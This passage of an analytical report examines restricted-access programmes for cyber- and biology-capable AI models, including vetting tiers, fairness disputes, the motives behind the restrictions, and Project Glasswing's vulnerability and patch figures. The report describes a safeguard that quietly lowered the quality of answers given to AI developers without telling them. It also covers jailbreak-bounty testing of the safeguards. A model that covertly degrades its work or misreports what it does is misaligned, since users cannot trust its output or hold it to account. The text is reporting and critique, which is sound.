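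| Stolen credentials | Multi-factor sign-in, short-lived or disabled keys, company-controlled devices in the upper tiers | Physical security key for individuals, approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Resale to customers | Internal use only, unless Anthropic approves a service or product | No resale or customer use, with a separate programme for partners |
| Misuse by an approved person | Retained records, human review, user limits, background checks, remaining blocks | Remaining safeguards, access only for selected users and projects |

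The controls against stolen credentials are the most convincing because they are technical and don't depend on judging anyone's character. An identity check helps against a criminal impersonating someone else, but not against a real security tester with a clean record who decides to steal from a client.

Misuse by an approved person is the hardest of the four to prevent. A penetration test and a criminal break-in can involve exactly the same requests to the model, which can't verify whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its list of evidence for testing firms includes no such confirmation, even though these firms test other organisations' systems. The firms may test only systems they are authorised to assess, but a dishonest firm could ignore that rule.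 Anthropic could ask for the client's written permission before each test, but that would slow the work down, and many clients would object to an AI company knowing which of their systems were about to be tested.

Without such a check, the main protection is that Anthropic can find misuse in its records and withdraw access. This may prevent another attack, but someone may already have been harmed by then.

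The rules on resale address a real danger, because if a firm could put an unrestricted model inside a product, its customers could use the model without passing any checks. Anthropic therefore accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or read its raw output, but not yet for products in which customers can write their own prompts. OpenAI bars customer-facing use under Daybreak and directs companies that want it to the Daybreak Partner Program.

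These rules also affect competition. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Other security companies need Anthropic's approval to build products on its restricted models, so the rules that guard against resale also let Anthropic decide which rivals can sell similar products using those models.

### Biology programmes

Access programmes for biology models have to consider the laboratory as well as the user, and an institution can be responsible for what happens in its laboratories. OpenAI therefore limits GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, to qualified organisations.

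OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate scheme that the company is still building for researchers who want fewer restrictions on its other services. The scheme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. The company considers each institution's governance and safety, including its biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause considerable difficulty for some researchers doing beneficial work.

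The biosafety condition is clearly relevant to risk. The service agreement is less relevant, since being a customer doesn't make a laboratory safer, but it does give OpenAI a contract to enforce and an institution to hold responsible. It also excludes careful scientists whose universities have no such agreement.

After the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would still pass questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan for academic and non-profit laboratories, in which the head of a laboratory can qualify and then add its other researchers. Even biologists and chemists on this plan still had to use Opus models for their professional work.

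Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to close this gap. The company reportedly approves standard use for a whole team, renewed yearly, and high-risk use for a single project, renewed every six months. Anthropic's own page on Mythos 5.2 doesn't list these terms. If they are accurate, approving high-risk use by project would address a risk that an identity check misses. A team with a good reason to study how one virus escapes immunity could have no good reason to ask the same questions about another.

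Approval in one field doesn't carry over to the other. A penetration tester with Specialized Access is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards. This is sensible, since being skilled and honest in testing banks' computers is no evidence that someone should get help with biological viruses.

### The fairness dispute

In April 2026, OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It nevertheless limited its most permissive models to customers it had approved, and it now requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The criteria for Daybreak include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Favouring organisations whose work protects many others is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it is still a central decision about whose defence takes priority.

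OpenAI could answer that it restricts particular tools rather than defence itself. Anyone can use its ordinary models to review code, plan for threats and repair flaws. OpenAI also says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access, so a wealthy customer can't simply buy a place. This answer is persuasive for exploit development, which many defenders never need. It is less persuasive for incident response and malware analysis. Both are plainly defensive, yet Blue users still face the standard safeguards when they use OpenAI's newest models for them.

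Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argued in June that access to models had become another advantage, and that AI companies were helping to decide which defenders got it. Two testing firms with equally good staff may do very different work if only one has an approved account. The other may then lose clients and the references that would have helped it qualify.

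Anthropic has partly met this objection. Its October announcement, republished in Spanish in Nex Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, lists regional hospitals, municipal utilities and small security firms among those eligible for Defense Access. An individual subscription is enough to apply. The two-day target is short, and there is no minimum size.

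The remaining obstacle for small organisations is the security they need before they can join. A town's water company with one technician may not have phishing-resistant sign-in, and may not know how to replace its long-lived keys. Anthropic has a good reason for these requirements, because an attacker who broke into a poorly protected company could take over its access to Mythos. But the organisations that most need help often won't be able to meet them. They can hire an approved firm that offers a managed service, if they can afford one. Anthropic could also give small public bodies practical help to meet the requirements.

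Independent researchers have a stronger complaint. In 2025, supporters of differential access proposed that researchers who proved their identity should be able to request exploits, but neither company's standard application process now offers this to individuals. Anthropic's Defense Access covers independent bug bounty work and vulnerability validation, and Help Net Security reports that researchers with a record of reporting flaws may qualify. But exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations.

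There is a case for letting companies but not individuals apply for Red Team Access. A company can check its employees' backgrounds, control their devices and notice when a colleague behaves strangely, whereas nobody supervises a person working alone. Yet the rule admits applications from a company that registered 13 months ago and employs two certified testers, and excludes a researcher who has reported flaws responsibly for ten years and may be easier to trust. Letting individuals apply on the strength of a long public record, with full data retention and a physical security key, would fix this without opening the tier to everyone.

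Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access too, but many have little time or money to use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help these volunteers. Anthropic is starting with a small number of larger grants, so a volunteer who maintains an obscure program alone may not benefit for some time.

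Access has widened unevenly outside the United States. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says these included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Access for individuals depends more on where they live, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve people where it is unavailable, whatever their record.

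The evidence Anthropic accepts may also favour British and American firms. Of the three testing accreditations it gives as examples, CHECK is a British government scheme, FedRAMP is an American one, and CREST operates internationally. Firms elsewhere can use a CVE credit or the small-firm route instead, but British and American firms are more likely to have one of these accreditations already.

Rejected applicants have few ways to challenge a decision. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Some secrecy is justified, because impostors could use a detailed explanation to pass next time. But the checks can go wrong, as when OpenAI found a technical fault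 in its verification process and removed access from some individual Blue users. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Neither company's help pages offer an appeal to anyone outside the company.

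## Safety, scarce computing power or sales: the evidence on motive

Access rules that keep criminals out can also benefit the company that wrote them. Outsiders can only infer why Anthropic or OpenAI restricted a model from what each company did. The usual explanations are that the model is dangerous, that computing power is scarce, or that the restriction helps sales, and a company would be expected to act differently under each.

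### Five tests

Anyone can observe who gets access, what they pay, what everyone else goes without, what the developer says would lead it to widen access, and what happens to access once the developer has more processors. The table shows what we would expect to see if the only motive were safety, scarce computing power or sales.

| What outsiders can observe | If the reason is danger | If the reason is scarce computing power | If the reason is sales |
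|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test | Purpose and trustworthiness | Place in a queue, expected usage or ability to pay | Value as a customer, investor or advertisement |
| Price | No premium over a public version of the same model | High while capacity is short, lower as it grows | A premium for exclusivity, or free use to win important customers |
| Capabilities withheld | Only the dangerous ones, once the developer can separate them | Whatever uses most computing power, harmless or not | Those that customers prize or rivals could copy |
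| Stated condition for wider release | Better safeguards, or repairs by defenders | More processors, or a cheaper model | Vague or absent |
| When capacity grows | The restriction stays | The restriction eases | The restriction stays while it pays |

A company's stated condition for wider release is weak evidence of its motive until the company acts on it, because it can announce any condition it likes. Keeping a model restricted after computing capacity has grown is stronger evidence, because the company is then turning away customers it could serve. This helps distinguish safety concerns from a shortage of computing power, but not from a sales motive, since a company that profits from exclusivity would do the same. The price and the abilities the company withholds are more useful for distinguishing safety from sales.

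### What the Mythos Preview launch left open

In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, and limited them to cybersecurity work, according to the model's system card. A developer worried about danger would do this, but several of these organisations also mattered to Anthropic's business. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the journalist Emily Chang named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as some of the company's biggest backers. All four were launch partners. Their products run much of the internet, so somebody with no stake in Anthropic would probably have chosen them too, and the partners also included the non-profit Linux Foundation. The choice of organisations therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic restricted access for safety or for sales.

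Anthropic withheld the whole model, so nobody outside could pay to use it even for ordinary programming or writing. At first sight, this is harder to explain by danger. Anthropic said that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less risky Opus model. Its later announcement of Fable 5 supports this account. Anthropic mentioned there that Opus 4.6, its best public model in April, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, so it had no existing ones to add to Mythos Preview.

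Anthropic may have been waiting for the model to cost less to serve, as well as for better safeguards. Documents that leaked before the launch described the model as very expensive to serve and mentioned work to make it much more efficient before any general release. By June Anthropic had built new classifiers and was selling the next version of the model for 60 per cent less. Either change could explain when a public version appeared, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

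### What the June release separated

The June release is better evidence because fewer things changed at once. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on the same day at the same price. Both versions need roughly the same computing power to answer a question, so a shortage of it can't explain why a customer could get Fable 5 but not Mythos 5.

At the time, Anthropic was also limiting how long subscribers could use Fable 5 without paying extra. It attributed this limit to capacity, but attributed its restriction on hacking abilities to danger. By November, every paid plan from Pro to Enterprise included the newest Fable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.2 to users it had vetted. It had eased only the capacity restriction, which counts strongly against scarcity as the reason for withholding the hacking abilities.

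Limited computing power may still have affected how many vetted organisations got access, and how soon. Axios reported that in June Anthropic was working on a standard application process for Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline for it. The process did not open until October. A company short of processors could apply a sincere safety test and still admit applicants slowly.

### The dispute over computing power

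Sources disagree about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to give more users access in the spring. In late April it wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, bringing the total to roughly 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relies on Bloomberg's interview with an unnamed official, gives both computing power and security as the reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported that David Sacks, who advised the administration on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises the Journal's report, Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

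Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Compute is not a constraint."

Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI agreed with the officials, telling investors that Anthropic had delayed Mythos because it lacked computing power. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and capital and is unlikely to have seen its capacity figures. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who has no such interest, told the Financial Times that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand and might be unable to share Mythos more widely, according to AI Directory. But Schneier was also an outsider. Only Anthropic knew the figures, and it had an obvious reason to reassure its customers.

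The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more open about the general shortage, telling Chang that Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, an annual pace of about eightyfold. He denied that the company had bought too little computing power by any reasonable standard, and said that a company with enough demand could get more within a month or two. Still, The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) notes that Anthropic had begun to limit how much people could use Claude, particularly at certain times of day.

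Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are talking about different releases. The White House rejected a plan to add 70 organisations to a list of 50, a small expansion for which Anthropic could well have had the processors. Opening Mythos Preview to every Claude customer would have required far more computing power. The company had to ration Fable 5 in June, when it charged 60 per cent less for the model and had had two more months to add capacity, so it would almost certainly have had to ration Mythos Preview in April. The statement that "compute is not a constraint" can therefore be true of the rejected plan without applying to a general release.

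Even so, scarce computing power alone is a poor explanation for a closed list of users. A company with too few processors can raise its price, cap usage or start a waiting list without asking what customers intend to do. Anthropic used some of these methods for Fable 5. It could have done the same with Mythos Preview, whose price was already high enough to put off most casual users. Instead, it admitted people based on how they planned to use the model.

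Scarce computing power probably reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos Preview. Suppose an hour on a group of processors can produce either 10 million output tokens from Opus 4.6 or 2 million from Mythos Preview. At the list prices of $25 and $125 per million, the hour earns $250 either way. If Opus customers were already keeping the processors busy, Anthropic gave up little immediate revenue by withholding the newer model. A company with idle processors would have given up much more. This example assumes that each model's price was proportional to the computing power it used, as *Release tension* infers from the fivefold price difference.

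This complicates Amodei's claim, in the published summary of the interview, that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. The summary gives no figure. The claim is plausible over a longer period, because a new model earns most of its money before a better one replaces it. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the most advanced models lose their value within months, leaving developers very little time to recover the cost of training. A two-month delay takes up a large part of that time, and some customers may also have gone to a competitor. But while its processors were fully in use, Anthropic would have lost less from each day of delay than the model's list price suggests.

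### Prices and credits

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so participants paid nothing at first. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. After that initial period, Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as Opus 4.6. Later versions cost much less.

| 2026 | Price of Anthropic's top public model (input / output, per million tokens) | Price of the restricted Mythos model |
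|---|---|---|
| April | Opus 4.6: $5 / $25 | Mythos Preview: $25 / $125, after the credits |
| June | Fable 5: $10 / $50 | Mythos 5: $10 / $50 |
| November | Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | Mythos 5.2: $8 / $40 |

The credits are evidence against a plan to make quick money from the model. They average roughly $2 million for each of about 50 organisations. At list price, the full sum would pay for at least 8,000 attempts, of 100 million tokens each, at AISI's simulated network attack. The credits are also some evidence against a shortage of computing power, because a company with none to spare would hesitate to give away that much.

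But the real cost to Anthropic was lower than $100 million, because that figure was a maximum and valued the credits at Anthropic's own list price. If serving the model cost half the list price, the company could have lost at most $50 million. Software companies also give away trials to win customers, and these participants included some of the largest buyers of software in the world. Anthropic may have given the model away so that defenders would start repairs at once, so that large companies would depend on it by the time they had to pay, or both.

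The prices since June are more informative, because they show that Anthropic does not charge extra per token for the less restricted model. An approved security team now pays the same $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 as any other developer pays for Fable 5.2. The faster mode also costs the same for both, at $16 and $80. If Anthropic were selling exemption from its safeguards, it should be charging more for Mythos 5.2, and customers who spent two months lobbying for access would presumably have paid more.

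Equal prices don't show how much each customer buys. A bank that joins a verification programme to test its defences may also move its ordinary programming to Claude, and Anthropic earns money from both. The company can also profit from a restricted model without selling access to it, as it does through its own product, Claude Security. Equal prices in June also don't establish why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, when there was no public version to compare it with.

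Those prices do weaken one argument from April. *Release tension* reasonably took the high price of Mythos Preview as a sign that the model put a heavy load on Anthropic's infrastructure, and that Anthropic would therefore admit new customers only as capacity allowed. The price has since fallen by 68 per cent, but the restriction on hacking abilities remains. Part of the fall may reflect competition rather than lower running costs, but either way, high running costs can't explain why Mythos 5.2 is still restricted.

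### Protection from copying

A restriction can also help sales by making the model harder to imitate. In February Anthropic had complained that three Chinese laboratories were distilling its models, which means training their own models on the outputs. A laboratory can't do this with a model it can't use, and *Release tension* lists this protection among the benefits of restricted access for developers.

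Anthropic has a real safety reason to block distillation, because its identity checks would be useless if a rival copied a model's hacking ability and published the weights. But Fable 5's distillation classifier also protects Anthropic's revenue, and no test of the classifier could show which purpose came first.

A wish to stop competitors from copying the model through distillation could help explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but it only weakly explains the restrictions on Mythos 5. If preventing copying had been the main aim, Anthropic would not have released Fable 5, because most Fable sessions get essentially the full performance of Mythos 5 and a competitor could learn a great deal from them. Anthropic mostly withheld help with hacking and biology, which is a small part of what a competitor would want to copy.

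Anthropic's treatment of AI developers is much stronger evidence of a commercial motive. At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard, which made it less useful for building advanced language models. Anthropic reduced the quality of the answers without telling users, instead of passing their requests to a weaker model as it did with the other safeguards. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic said it was worried that Fable would speed up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but less well protected.

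This safeguard hindered, almost by definition, Anthropic's present or future competitors. Anthropic's argument would justify exempting a laboratory whose safeguards are as good as its own, much as a penetration tester can apply for the Cyber Verification Program. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the policy with no such exemption, and notes that Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Secrecy made matters worse, because customers who don't know they are getting worse answers can't complain or take their work elsewhere.

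After criticism, Anthropic agreed to pass these requests to Opus 4.8 and to tell users when it does. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* objects that Fable 5 still won't use its newest abilities to help AI researchers, and says the safety argument "rang hollow". This objection is persuasive for this safeguard but not for the restrictions on exploits, which mostly exclude people who aren't competitors and address a danger that tests have measured.

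Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, accepts that Mythos probably was better at finding and exploiting flaws and that Anthropic's cautious release was justified. He also thinks the company's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments. But he is troubled by how often those arguments support doing what is good for business. For example, Anthropic wants to sell directly to the people who use its models, because a company that only supplies models to other software makers is easy to replace. Restricting what those software makers can use would help Anthropic sell directly, and it could justify the restrictions on safety grounds.

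*Release tension* gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool that companies like partly because it lets them switch between different developers' models. Cursor can't offer a model it has no access to, so a customer who wants the newest one may choose Anthropic's Claude Code instead. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that laboratories could keep their best models for their own products. It acknowledges that this would probably wipe out their revenue from selling access to other companies.

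Anthropic has done little of this. It sells Fable 5.2 through its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so other software makers can use nearly all of the model's capabilities. The concern applies mainly to security products, where Anthropic decides which of Claude Security's rivals may build on Mythos 5.2.

Thompson's other example was the data Anthropic retains for safety monitoring. Anthropic promised not to train models on these prompts and answers, but Thompson suspected that it eventually would, because real usage data is so valuable for improving a model. So far the evidence points the other way, since Anthropic plans to let some companies store the records themselves, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted them for training.

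### The scaling-policy footnote

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It also concluded in the card that catastrophic risks "remain low".

Anthropic told the public that a model was too dangerous to release, but its own safety rules did not require it to withhold the model. A critic can therefore argue that the company may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of processors or the value of an exclusive launch.

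Anthropic's defenders can also cite its disclosure that its rules did not require the restriction. The company did more than the minimum its rules set, gave up at least some revenue, and could easily have left the fact out.

Both readings make too much of the footnote, because the conclusion about low risk covers only the four dangers Anthropic lists: making known chemical and biological weapons, making new ones, misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions), and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Cyberattacks are not on the list. The system card covers hacking in a separate chapter and attributes the restriction largely to the model's hacking abilities. The conclusion therefore doesn't show that the danger from hacking was low, and Anthropic never claimed that it did.

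The list does rule out biology as Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. By June it had become more worried, and it said it was no longer sure that its narrow blocks on bioweapons questions were enough.

The footnote matters more for what it implies about accountability, because a decision that rests on no written rule has no written conditions for ending it. Anthropic said it would release similar abilities once its safeguards were good enough, but it had published no standard by which outsiders could judge this. In June it announced that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". It had considerable evidence, which included a test in which outside hackers competed for rewards. In more than 1,000 hours,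 they found no universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards on many different tasks. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic alone decided that this was acceptable.

### Publicity

An exclusive launch attracts attention, which helps sell products even if nobody pays a premium for the exclusive one. *Release tension* describes how, days after the announcement, the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join Project Glasswing. JPMorganChase had been the only bank on the project's first list of participants.

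In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" and said it had worked. He suspected that OpenAI restricted its own model a week later partly to share the attention. Sceptics had said much the same about GPT-2 in 2019. Yet Schneier accepted that the new models could write working exploits without human help, and that people who were panicking were right about the problem, though nobody could predict its timing.

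Four days later, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), he and David Lie called Anthropic's decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness", but complained that nobody outside the company could check it. Anthropic had reported that its security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89 per cent of the time, but not how often the model raised false alarms in sound code.

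Selective reporting fits a publicity campaign, but it also fits a company that was hurrying to warn people and had its best examples to hand. Independent tests are a better guide. Tests by AISI soon confirmed that Mythos Preview was better at attacking weakly defended networks than any model AISI had tested before, so Anthropic's publicity was largely accurate on this point. Publicity explains how Anthropic presented the restriction better than it explains why the restriction has lasted, since by November Mythos was no longer new and Anthropic was inviting even individuals to apply.

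### The same tests for GPT-Rosalind

The access rules for OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, pass fewer of these tests. When OpenAI introduced the model in April, it admitted only qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Checking an organisation's purpose and biosafety fits a safety motive. Restricting access to enterprises and to the United States fits less well, because a careful university laboratory in Denmark is no more dangerous than a drug company in Boston. OpenAI may have found American companies easier to check and to hold to a contract, but they are also the customers that a company selling to the drug industry would approach first.

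The capability OpenAI withholds also doesn't closely match the danger. OpenAI restricts all of GPT-Rosalind, including its help with ordinary tasks such as finding literature, whereas Anthropic's later safeguards block particular subjects and leave most of the model open. Price can't be used to infer the motive, because there is no public version of GPT-Rosalind to compare it with.

In September OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide. This looks more like the next stage of a product launch than a response to new evidence about biological risk, although it could also mean that OpenAI had learned to check foreign applicants. The case for a commercial motive is therefore stronger for GPT-Rosalind than for Mythos 5, but it is still circumstantial, because a cautious developer with a new biology model might have taken the same steps in the same order.

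### Motive and effect

A restriction can reduce risk whatever the developer's motive. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview purely because it was short of processors, a ransomware gang would still have been unable to use the model in April, and the companies with access could still have repaired their software. A developer with no commercial interest could also restrict a model and fail to reduce risk, because an impostor passed its checks or a rival released an equally capable model the following week.

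A company's motive for restricting a model does not show whether the restriction works. That depends on whether attackers had substitutes and whether defenders used the time the restriction gave them. Some critics mistakenly treat Anthropic's shortage of processors as proof that Mythos was harmless, and some supporters of the restriction make the same mistake when they treat the company's lost revenue as proof that the public was safer.

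Motive matters more for predicting what a developer will do next. If a developer restricts access because computing power is scarce, the restriction will end when new processors arrive, even if hospitals have not yet installed the security patches they need. If it restricts access to increase sales, the restriction may continue long after open-weight models have caught up, which will harm the defenders it excludes. Only a developer responding to danger has a reason to ease the restriction when the danger falls, and it may misjudge the danger.

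Outsiders can guard against all these possibilities without knowing what anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI believes. Schneier and Lie propose independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. An auditor who knew the false-alarm rate, the spare capacity and the reasons for each refusal could check whether a restriction still matched the danger. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind. Anthropic still decided who got in when it moved Glasswing's members into its expanded verification programme six months later.

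## What happened once restricted programmes were running

Giving defenders early access reduces risk only if they fix flaws during that period and attackers don't have the same capability. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations, many of which had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks. The company promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. Anthropic and its partners have since published much more about how many flaws the model found than about how many of them remain.

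### The first results from Project Glasswing

The first report came out on 22 May, well before the deadline. According to Anthropic, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws (the top two of four levels), and together they had found more than 10,000. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

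Mozilla's result is the most useful because it shows how many flaws were repaired. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may have come from a longer or better organised search. Either way, the fixes serve the purpose of giving defenders a head start, and they reach most Firefox users through automatic updates.

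Anthropic chose these examples, and outsiders could check few of them. By convention, researchers keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

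The figures for open-source software supported his view. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain open-source programs, and they had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most of the 90-day periods had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many already had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. If the first reason had been the main one, the share of flaws patched should have risen steeply by the autumn.

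### From 10,000 flaws to 129,000

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. In October, it announced that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. Help Net Security reports that more than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical.

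The count of serious flaws rose from 10,000 in May to 33,000 in October, a little over threefold, while the number of partners quadrupled. This comparison is rough, because the October figure includes Anthropic's own scans and leaves out flaws that nobody had yet rated. It is still fairer than comparing the partners' total with the May figure, which counted only serious flaws. That comparison would show almost thirteenfold growth.

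The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners contributed to. ETV Bharat counts 33 reports, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) attributes them to 33 organisations, about a sixth of the programme. The organisations sorted their findings in different ways, so one might count the same mistake in ten places as ten flaws while another counts it as one. A few very large totals could also have raised the average, which is about 3,900 flaws per report.

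Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times this figure, or some 645,000 flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Scaling the survey result up to all partners gives a similar number, but this assumes that partners that did not report found as many flaws as those that did. That seems optimistic, because most partners joined in June or later and had less time to search before the survey period ended, and because an organisation with little to report has less reason to answer a survey.

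The survey's most serious gap is in its data on repairs. Fewer than half of the reports gave the number of flaws patched, often because work was still under way. Punto Informatico puts the total so far at more than 9,300 patches. Dividing that by all the flaws found gives about 7 per cent, which understates the share repaired because the flaw count includes organisations that gave no patch count. If the organisations that did give one had found half the flaws, the share would be about 14 per cent, or higher if some patches fixed several flaws. Nobody outside the partners can make a better estimate, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without telling anyone.

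### Found, reported, fixed and installed

The number of vulnerabilities discovered is a poor measure of safety, as a flaw in wolfSSL shows. This cryptography library runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate.

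At that point nobody was safer. Someone first had to confirm that the flaw was real, check that no fix existed and write a report. The library's maintainers then had to write and release a patch, which they did. But wolfSSL is built into other products, so a router maker, for instance, has to add the repaired library to its own software and send out an update, which the router's owner has to install. A router that is never updated still has the flaw, and attackers can now study the patch to learn how to exploit it.

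Anthropic publishes counts for the first three stages of its open-source work on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the wording from 22 May, which can be compared with the figures Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November.

| Open-source scanning | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
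| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with patches doubled in just over five months, and the number of patches grew faster than the number of reports. Despite this progress, nearly 4,500 reported flaws still have no known fix, although some of those reports will be mistaken and many were recent. If the 90-day periods had been the main obstacle, a steep rise should have followed, but it did not.

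Much of the delay occurs before maintainers are told about a flaw. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw and judge its severity. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this process. Some of the others were duplicates or had already been reported. Anthropic says many more are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

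Anthropic has no count for the final stage, installing the patches. It acknowledges that a released patch may not be widely installed, and says patches are a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed flaws. The number of computers still running the faulty code would be an even better measure, but it may be impossible to determine for a library used in thousands of products.

Companies that own their code can skip several of these steps. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. At the time, the tool used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. So who owned the code greatly affected how quickly it was repaired, and many repairs did not need the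 restricted model.

### The argument over 217 fixes

The security company VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed Glasswing since April and takes a much harsher view. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger as 217. The ledger is a list in which Anthropic records each finding in coded form, so that outsiders can later confirm it has not altered the details. In November it had 7,349 entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks them down as follows:

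| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic's ledger lists about 4 per cent of the flaws reported to maintainers as fixed, a third of the share on its dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two, explains that the dashboard's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

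The larger number is probably the better estimate of repairs. In other research, VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic. Maintainers usually publish an entry once a fix is ready, so 442 entries would be surprising if there were only 217 fixes. VulnCheck also emphasises that Anthropic marked only 15 more flaws as fixed between 8 September and 2 November, while adding nearly 12,000 possible ones. But it notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so slow record-keeping may partly explain the low count.

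Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck reads the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That worry is reasonable, but the duplicates are poor evidence for it. When someone else already knew about a flaw, Anthropic may withdraw the entry instead, and there are far fewer withdrawals than duplicates.

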